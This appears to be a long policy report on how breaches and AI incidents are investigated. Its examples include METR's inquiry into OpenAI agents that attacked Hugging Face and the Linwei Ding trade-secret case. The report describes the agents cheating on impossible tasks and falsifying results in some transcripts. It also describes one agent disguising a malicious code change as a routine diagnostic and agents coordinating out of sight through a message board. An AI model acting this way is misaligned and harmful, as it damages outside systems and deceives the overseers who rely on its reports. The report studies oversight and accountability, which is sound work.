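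During the second visit, the researchers checked how much was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which were about the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

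OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected the earlier ones by searching for signs of an intrusion. This time it used a simpler rule, which picked out every transcript from the test and period in question that mentioned the message board. The researchers drew another random sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty. If the true share were 96%, researchers would still trace 99 or more messages about 9% of the time:

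0.96¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.96⁹⁹ × 0.04 ≈ 0.087

Many transcripts were also missing some of an agent's actions, so the researchers estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. On this last visit they learned that agents had falsified some of the results in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests as far as the researchers could tell.

If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its account would have relied on a minority of the evidence, which the company under investigation had selected. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry twice. The researchers also had some leverage, because they could have published the gaps as a limitation, which would have made OpenAI look bad. In future inquiries, the reviewer should propose the rule for selecting records and test its coverage on the first day.

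### Analysis by one of the models involved

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and it produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but often had to rely on the model's conclusions. They saw no practical alternative in the time they had, though they thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes.

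GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no specific case of it lying to them but couldn't rule this out. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it a routine diagnostic. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem.

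This weakness affects some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board comes from counting files, and someone else could repeat the count. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people deserves less trust, because it depends on the model recognising deception and reporting it. Reviewers could have a different developer's model repeat the most sensitive parts of the analysis. A lab is unlikely to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could let reviewers run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in its investigation.

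### The redaction summary statement

The report includes a statement near the top that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." METR calls this a redaction summary statement. The reviewers first try to agree with the lab on wording that describes what it has removed. If the lab has removed something important and they can't agree on how to describe it, the reviewers have to say so in the statement. This lets the lab keep its secrets without hiding from readers that important evidence has been removed.

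The redactions at OpenAI included details of how the company had trained and used the unreleased model. The researchers' confidential version contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

The statement reflects the reviewers' judgement of what is important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered models that four companies were using internally, acknowledges that this judgement is subjective. In that exercise, METR let companies remove some interesting supporting details without qualifying its statement. The statement also covers only what the lab removed from the draft, not records the lab never showed the reviewers, so the measurement of the transcripts' completeness was at least as important.

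### Was it independent?

Some readers praised the three researchers but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. One wanted a neutral body with the same access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary.

Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI admitted the outside researchers while it was still working out what had happened. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, switched off filters that were blocking their analysis and raised their usage limits for its models.

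The researchers also acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with the labs, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers. They write that this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. OpenAI returned drafts with comments or redactions four times, and some of its comments were about emphasis and tone. A forensic firm that hopes for repeat business faces similar pressure. METR has no fees to lose, but it could lose the access it needs to do this work.

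The inquiry gave the public evidence about the agents that OpenAI could have kept to itself, and it would be unfair to dismiss that because the terms were narrow. But "independent investigation" suggests to most people that somebody examined the company's conduct, and nobody was assigned to do that here. The precedent could also do harm if another lab copied the exclusions and ended its inquiry after two days.

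### METR's own list

In July, shortly before the inquiry began, METR published a list of what it thought a full investigation requires. The Decoder summarised the list, and Wijk and colleagues name several items on it that their agreement left out.

| What METR wants | What the researchers got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions | Answered |
| Which safeguards were active | Partly answered; how well they worked was out of scope |
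| How the agents' reasoning developed | Answered |
| Whether agents tried to deceive people | Answered with limited confidence |
| Whether copies of the models worked together | Answered |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Excluded |
| Whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances | Excluded |
| How training produced the behaviour | Excluded |
| Whether the planned remedies would work | Excluded |
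| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | No; training was out of scope |
| Experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see what changes | No; training was out of scope |
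| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site |

The three outside researchers got most of what they needed to describe the agents' behaviour, but very little that would help explain it. They could show that impossible tasks led agents to cheat, but couldn't find out why so many agents were willing to break into another company's systems, or whether a later model would do the same. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the agreement didn't allow the outside researchers to pursue this.

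METR had said that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and this inquiry fits that description. A second inquiry into the causes should follow. If the first agreement doesn't commit the lab to one, the lab can present the narrow report as the end of the matter. OpenAI was sensible to deactivate and encrypt the model involved as a safety measure, but it should keep a secure copy available for reviewers to test under supervision.

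### METR at Anthropic

METR obtained broader terms at Anthropic. On 31 August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. On 9 September, it announced a signed agreement covering all four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

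| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which the parties can extend |
| Period covered | Fixed by OpenAI | May go beyond the dates of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Result | Report on 26 August | None published by mid-November, as far as is known |

The wider access should be particularly useful for the fourth incident, which Anthropic had not examined as closely as the others. Anthropic had already changed its explanation of the first three, so METR can also check whether the evidence supports the new one. METR may still get less access than was announced, and it will have to state in its report what it received.

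The eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November. METR published two documents about Anthropic the next day, but they concern the use of AI to speed up AI research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this work is separate from the inquiry into the incidents. An extension would be a good reason for the delay, since METR had expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

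The two November documents give some idea of how Anthropic treats METR's findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes all the redactions that were important to METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR can publish a disagreement with a lab that gives it access.

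The other document fared much worse. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. METR could still publish its main findings, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

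That is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret. After a breach, the lab would have a similar argument for hiding weaknesses it hasn't repaired, but one that loses force as it repairs them. A breach agreement could therefore give each redaction an expiry date, perhaps a year after the report, and require the lab to justify any extension to the reviewers.

### Reviewers who are already inside

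OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, but it took until 29 July to agree on terms with the researchers and until 15 August to provide a nearly complete set of transcripts. A lab could avoid much of this delay with a standing agreement that settles access, confidentiality and publication before a breach. Because the lab would negotiate in advance, it also wouldn't know which exclusions would later protect it.

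A further step is to embed outside researchers as evaluators who work inside the lab continuously. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the withheld information.

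Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

METR has the third tier. The first tier is too weak for investigating a breach, because Anthropic could keep an unwelcome finding private by withholding approval. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and any limits on access. Private interviews matter most after a breach, since an engineer may not want to criticise a manager who is in the room. The negotiations were evidently difficult, as Reuters had reported that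 week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Even METR's access has limits that could matter after a breach. Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. If someone gets hold of customers' accounts, as the people who used Mythos Preview may have done at a supplier, much of the evidence will be in customer records. The exclusion of privileged information could be a bigger problem, because a lab that has its lawyers commission the forensic work might be able to withhold the best analysis of a breach from outside researchers. A standing agreement should therefore guarantee access to logs, disk images and other raw evidence, regardless of who has analysed it for the lab.

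*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for outside audits, which offer a way to compare inquiries with such different terms. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time, while at the highest they continuously verify its claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The inquiry at OpenAI seems to belong near the bottom of this scale, because it was short and relied on OpenAI to assemble the data. Embedded evaluators come closer to continuous verification, but a lab could still withhold records from them.

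To guard against that, reviewers need evidence the lab doesn't control. They could compare the lab's logs with those of its cloud provider or the victim, or have the lab send its logs to a separate archive as they are created. Publishing an assurance level would also make it harder to present a weak inquiry as thorough. The level should reflect the access reviewers actually had, which may be less than the agreement promised.

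### Too few reviewers

Few organisations do this work, and METR is involved at several labs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR had six people embedded at Anthropic in October, when it was also supposed to be investigating the four incidents.

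Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement and hopes it will become standard. Krell also prefers it to having no outsiders at all, so the two mainly disagree about how much confidence it deserves.

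A rough calculation supports Krell. METR's risk report listed 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions. If each took three people eight weeks to investigate, all of them would take 44 × 3 × 8 = 1,056 person-weeks, or about 20 years for one person. Most of the 44 don't need such a detailed investigation, and METR wants it only for the most serious. But two serious incidents in the same month would occupy all six of the people at Anthropic and stop their regular work.

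More money would help, but METR doesn't accept payment from the labs it assesses. The labs could instead pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could use it to train reviewers and assign them to cases. This arrangement would also address the objection, reported by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. It would take time to set up, and each additional reviewer would add a security risk. METR had its own break-in in March 2026, when the model key was stolen. Having reviewers work on the lab's hardware, as Anthropic does, reduces the risk.

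Reviewers also need the right skills for the breach. METR and Redwood know how to study a model's reasoning, which made them a good choice for an incident that the agents had caused. METR also has some security experience. It says one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But if a person has copied the weights, the evidence will mostly be in access logs, network traffic and the thief's private accounts. METR could question how thoroughly a forensic firm had searched the lab's logs, but it would have no way to access the thief's accounts.

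## Police, intelligence agencies and regulators

Police with a warrant can search a thief's devices and accounts, which neither the lab nor anyone it hires or invites to investigate may do. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies don't, and regulators can make the lab answer questions. But each agency has its own purpose, which seldom includes explaining a breach to the public.

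### What each agency can do

| Agency | What it can do that a private investigator can't | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and US Justice Department | Search homes, devices and accounts with a warrant, get help from foreign police, make arrests and prosecute | Catching and punishing offenders, countering foreign spies |
| Intelligence agencies | Compare a breach with secret information about foreign groups | Informing and warning the government |
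| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Combine reports from many victims with classified warnings | Protecting government systems and critical infrastructure |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | Test models with the help of other agencies' classified knowledge | Measuring what models can do and how secure they are |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Order companies to produce documents and answer questions | Protecting consumers and competition |
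| US Congress | Subpoena documents and witnesses, question them in public | Overseeing the government and writing laws |
| European AI Office | Demand information and access to a model, backed by fines | Enforcing the EU's AI Act |

Suppose a thief sends stolen weights to a rented server. The lab can find the server's address in its logs, but the hosting company will normally refuse to tell a private investigator who rented it. The FBI can require an American hosting company to preserve its records for 90 days while prosecutors apply for a court order to obtain the customer's name, payment details and the contents of the server. If the server is abroad, the Justice Department can ask that country's authorities for help under a treaty. This often takes months, and a government that sponsored the theft won't help.

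An intelligence agency may already be watching the group that broke in. It might recognise the group's server from an operation against another country, or intercept a conversation about the stolen model. The agency can rarely use such information in court without revealing its sources or methods. A lab may therefore receive only a hint, such as advice to examine a particular machine.

CISA and CAISI mostly depend on consent. CISA can help a victim look for an intruder if the victim invites it, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess the company's models, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His request suggests that the agencies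 could not compel OpenAI to provide that information.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which is a written, court-enforceable order for documents or answers. After a breach, it would typically ask whether the lab's security was as good as the lab had told its customers. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which is also binding but can take a long time to enforce. A letter from the committee's chairman has no legal force by itself. Committees have long maintained that attorney-client privilege doesn't bind them, so a lab might have to give Congress a forensic report that it could withhold from plaintiffs.

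In Europe, the AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents and other information from a model's provider. If these aren't enough, the office can examine the model through an interface or its source code, or have independent experts do so. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

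The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, so the European Commission's powers to enforce it suit an inquiry into whether a lab was careless, but are of little use for finding a thief. The powers took effect about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. As far as is known, the Commission has not announced a formal inquiry into that attack.

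### How Google caught Linwei Ding

*United States v. Linwei Ding* shows how a company's investigation and a criminal one can complement each other. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train AI models. He took documents about chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them, but no model weights.

Google's monitoring failed to detect his uploads for a year and a half. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 1,000 by May 2023. He copied text and screenshots into the Notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them. At the trial, Matt Linton of Google's security team explained that this removed details such as authors' names, which the monitoring software used to recognise internal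 documents.

According to The Wire China's report on the trial, Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of these, staff would have 600 false alarms to check every day.

Google did notice 66 files that Ding uploaded to another personal account in early December 2023. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior Google investigator, questioned him by video. Ding said he wasn't planning to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's information. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the start-up he was running in China. Fuller then closed the case.

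Fuller's inquiry was too narrow. Three weeks later, Google's staff searched Ding's full history and soon found the earlier uploads, so a longer search on 8 December would probably have exposed him. Ding was also in China during the call, while an intern in California scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was in the office. The indictment describes an automatic alert for this kind of mismatch between an employee's badge and network address, but Google failed to flag this one.

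On the night of 28 to 29 December, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up at an investors' event in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour but didn't lock his laptop until the following morning. By then he had come to the office and deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop, but its logs recorded the deletion and his personal account still held copies.

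### What the FBI added

Google's staff reviewed Ding's network history and found camera footage of the intern using Ding's badge. On 4 January 2024 they collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home. The next day they referred the case to the FBI and passed on what they had learned from his activity logs.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing. If Google had waited three more days, he would probably have left. Agents seized his own devices and his passport, and a week later they searched his two personal accounts under another warrant. The first account still contained more than 1,000 of Google's confidential files.

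Prosecutors had much evidence that Google had not noticed, including Ding's messages with business partners on the Chinese service WeChat and an email exchange in which, they said, he posed as a Google vice-president to give himself a reference. Google's logs could show that he had copied files, and the messages and emails helped to explain his motive.

Police also have to follow rules that a company's investigators don't. *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gives a clear example from Ding's case. Eighteen officers and agents arrived at about 6 a.m., broke down the door with a battering ram and handcuffed Ding at gunpoint. Two agents then questioned him in a car. They told him he was "free" but didn't read him his rights, and they held him for more than three hours. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the jury couldn't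 hear what Ding had said in the car, but he let prosecutors use the contents of the devices because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily.

The jury did hear Fuller describe his call with Ding. A company's investigators can normally question an employee without these warnings, but courts may treat them like police if the FBI directs their work. A lab that wants its interviews to be usable as evidence should therefore decide for itself whom to question and what to ask.

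### Charges, verdict and sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of all 14. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

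On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding's conviction, Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and left the theft counts in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. According to Courthouse News, he had accepted in an earlier ruling that an internal memo about selling services to public universities and local governments could support the espionage charge. But Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, and both the memo and his application to a Chinese government talent programme dated from December 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's conclusion that no rational jury could be sure what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files.

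The same problem could arise with stolen weights. An employee might copy a model and look for a buyer months later. Access logs would show when the copying happened, but prosecutors would need messages or other evidence from around that date to show whom the thief meant to help.

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and Ding asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, this was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

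| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First upload to Google's first questions | 21 May 2022 to 8 December 2023 | 18½ months |
| First questions to the outside tip | 8 to 28 December 2023 | 3 weeks |
| Tip to FBI referral | 28 December 2023 to 5 January 2024 | 8 days |
| Referral to search | 5 to 6 January 2024 | 1 day |
| Search to public charges | 6 January to 6 March 2024 | 2 months |
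| Charges to verdict | 6 March 2024 to 29 January 2026 | Almost 23 months |
| Verdict to sentence | 29 January to 1 September 2026 | 7 months |

The FBI acted very quickly once Google referred the case. The slowest stages were before the referral, when Google didn't know about the theft, and after the charges, when no one could do much more to stop the files from spreading. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone. The FBI's quick search may have prevented him from doing so, though he had already had the files for more than a year.

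### When the thief is abroad

Ding lived in California, so the FBI could go to his home. If he had caught his flight to China, prosecutors could still have charged him, but the United States has no extradition treaty with that country. Prosecuting foreign organisations is also difficult. On 13 July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* (2026) notes that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which means prosecutors can't bring the same charges again.

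Governments can use sanctions instead. A US law from early 2023, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, lets the government penalise foreign people and companies involved in stealing trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian and two companies linked to him, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

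On 19 October 2026 the department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. It accused MiraclePlus and the affiliates of providing Zhisuan's first financing. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus's denial could still be true if Zhisuan never received the money.

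Sanctions are much quicker than a trial and can reach companies that no American court could summon. But the government can impose them without convincing a jury, and the accused get little chance to challenge the evidence beforehand. A sanction therefore adds less to public knowledge of a breach than a conviction does, even if the accusation is right.

### The official response to the incidents of 2026

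There have been requests for an official investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face, but few if any results have been published so far. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but no criminal charges are publicly known.

On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation into the breach. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the effort. Other signatories included representatives of the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Public Citizen. According to MeriTalk, they wanted the government to work with independent auditors to establish how the breach happened, whether safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent another. They also wanted the findings to shape a rules-based process for assessing advanced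 models, building on an executive order of 2 June. The administration does not seem to have announced such an investigation.

That day J.B. Branch of Public Citizen complained that Congress had not yet responded to the attack with significant oversight. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) called for hearings and for Congress to obtain all the relevant technical reports. He particularly wanted to know what had happened after Hugging Face removed the agents and before OpenAI discovered their activity.

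Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September as chairman of the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management. He sent Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI continued its tests after seeing evidence of rogue activity, and he requested every case since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. The second request covers a much longer period than the one the outside researchers reviewed.

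Hawley called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless". He cited the researchers' findings, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the researchers had not determined when OpenAI learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own report supports part of his case, since the company resumed its hacking tests soon after the Artifactory takeover. It is less clear whether those who resumed the tests knew that agents were responsible. A committee can demand the internal messages that could settle this.

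In a statement reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. As far as is known, neither side has published answers to the 16 questions. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted from the start that the company would comply. House members had asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August, and it provided only some, on 31 August. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't neutral, but its doubt is reasonable while Hawley relies on a letter. A subpoena would better test how much Congress wants to know.

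The FTC is conducting an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it, although the FTC could add questions about the attack. This may become the most powerful American inquiry because the FTC can compel answers from several labs and compare them. But the FTC usually keeps the documents it receives confidential and can end an inquiry without publishing its findings.

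### Why labs hesitate to call

A lab that calls the authorities gives up control of the criminal case. Google couldn't decide which of its mistakes the jury would hear about, and Fuller had to explain in public how he had closed the first inquiry. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of insider threats had been "horrific". The lab still controls its own response, however. Google suspended Ding, locked his laptop and searched its logs before it called the FBI.

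Labs also worry that a trial would expose their secrets. A defence expert in the Ding case examined all 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. In a case about stolen weights, the defence might ask for the model itself or for details of the lab's security. US law requires judges to protect trade secrets in such trials, so a court can seal documents and limit who sees them. Prosecutors may not need the weights as evidence if access logs and matching hashes prove the copying. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it.

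A lab may also fear that reporting a breach will expose it to legal action. That fear is most realistic when its own agents were the intruders. US computer-crime law mainly punishes people who intentionally break into systems, so prosecutors would have difficulty charging a company whose agents attacked someone against its wishes. The FTC and private plaintiffs, however, don't have to prove that the company intended the attack. But staying silent gives the lab little protection, because the victim can call the police anyway, as Hugging Face did before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved.

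Concealing a breach can also be a crime. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a breach from the agency. Hackers had taken data on 57 million people, and Uber had paid them $100,000. A lab that hides a breach while answering the FTC's questions could face the same charge.

When agents investigate a breach, delay is a more realistic problem for the lab than losing its servers. The lab can't wipe a compromised machine until someone has copied the evidence on it, and on a training cluster even a day's wait could be expensive. The lab can shorten the wait by making the copies itself, with a proper chain of custody, and then rebuilding the machines. Some companies expect agents to take their servers, but the record of the Ding case gives little support to this fear. The FBI took devices from the suspect's home,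 while Google's staff collected his work laptop.

### Why the authorities can disappoint

Few public investigators know how a frontier lab works, and labs can offer people with that knowledge much higher salaries than a government can. The lack of expertise mattered little in the Ding case, where the main evidence was documents, badge records and messages. It would matter much more in a case like OpenAI's, where the AI agents had left messages for each other in folder names. Agencies can borrow specialists from CAISI, universities or government laboratories. They could also use staff from METR or a rival lab, but this would introduce the same conflicts of interest that make private reviews hard to trust.

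Victims often complain that they hand over evidence and hear nothing back. Some of this silence is necessary. US grand juries, which decide whether to bring serious federal charges, work in secret, partly to protect people who are never charged. Investigators also don't want a suspect to learn what they know. But an agency can usually tell a lab which network addresses to block without naming the suspect. The lab should ask at the start what information it will get back, and have at least one employee with a security clearance so it can receive classified warnings.

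The authorities also put prosecution ahead of learning from a breach. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret, so they have a reason to present the victim's security in a good light. The indictment of Ding, for example, described at some length Google's guards, cameras, activity logs and automatic alert for mismatched locations. It did not explain why that alert had failed to expose Ding, which is where an inquiry into the causes would have started.

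A trial can still make lessons public, because the defence has an incentive to reveal them and witnesses testify under oath. The Ding trial revealed much more about how Google monitors its employees than companies usually disclose after a theft. But this took two years, and most federal defendants plead guilty without a trial. Other labs needed to know at once that copying documents into a notes program could defeat this kind of monitoring. Google or the FBI could have warned them privately in January 2024 without harming the prosecution.

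### The government's own interests

A government that investigates a lab usually has a stake in the result. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that relies on a model may press for a quick assurance that the model is safe to use. The department also has a stronger claim than most customers to know whether someone has stolen the model, because an enemy could use a stolen copy to look for weaknesses.

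The US government also wants American labs to stay ahead of China's, which gives it a reason to treat them as partners. After the Ding verdict, the head of the FBI's San Francisco office praised the bureau's collaboration with Google, whose staff had closed their first inquiry three weeks before the tip. Cooperation is natural when the company is the victim of a crime, but it becomes a problem if the same officials later have to decide whether the company was negligent.

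At other times the government is a lab's opponent. In early 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. If Anthropic's systems had been breached then, the company might well have feared that officials would use the breach against it, and officials could have suspected the company of withholding information. Giving the case to an agency with no part in the dispute would help, although all federal agencies ultimately answer to the same president.

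Politics can also influence which suspects the authorities pursue. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The surviving convictions show that the theft was real, so his doubt mainly concerns the espionage charges. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, whose prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed. A lab that expects a Chinese culprit could make the same mistake by examining its Chinese employees first and overlooking a contractor's account. The Ding case is also evidence that courts can correct such errors, since the judge threw out the espionage counts even though the jury had taken less than three hours to convict.

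Courts can't correct a finding that the government never brings before them. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign state is running a stolen copy of an American model. The agency might keep this secret to protect the informant, to watch how the state uses the copy, or to continue using a software flaw that the thieves exploited. A president in the middle of trade talks might also want to avoid a public accusation. The lab could then keep telling its customers in good faith that it has found no evidence of theft.

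Some of this secrecy is justified, because an informant can be more useful than a public accusation. But the lab can protect its other models without knowing who has the stolen copy. An agency can tell a few cleared employees that thieves stole the weights and which copy they took, without revealing its source. If it won't, it should at least have to review that decision every few months and explain its reasons to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

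## Public investigation boards

A public investigation board exists only to establish causes and recommend changes. Police, regulators and intelligence agencies have other work, and they explain a breach to the public only when that helps with it. The United States has had a public investigation board for aviation for decades, and it had a weaker one for cyberattacks from 2022 to January 2025. Members of Congress proposed two new boards in the autumn of 2026.

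### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and selected accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. In testimony to the US Senate, Herr (2024) traced the board to a 1920s body and said its current version emerged only in the 1970s, after significant battles over its membership, size and independence.

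The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) left the Department of Transportation in 1975. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, so investigators inside the department might have had to blame their colleagues. The president appoints the NTSB's five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one political party. These rules don't fully protect the members. In May 2025 the White House removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

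After a major crash, NTSB specialists usually reach the site within a day and take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They can subpoena documents and witnesses. The board publishes the factual evidence in a public file and then, often one to two years after the crash, a report that states the probable cause. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the department, which includes the FAA, within 90 days and give public reasons for rejecting any of them.

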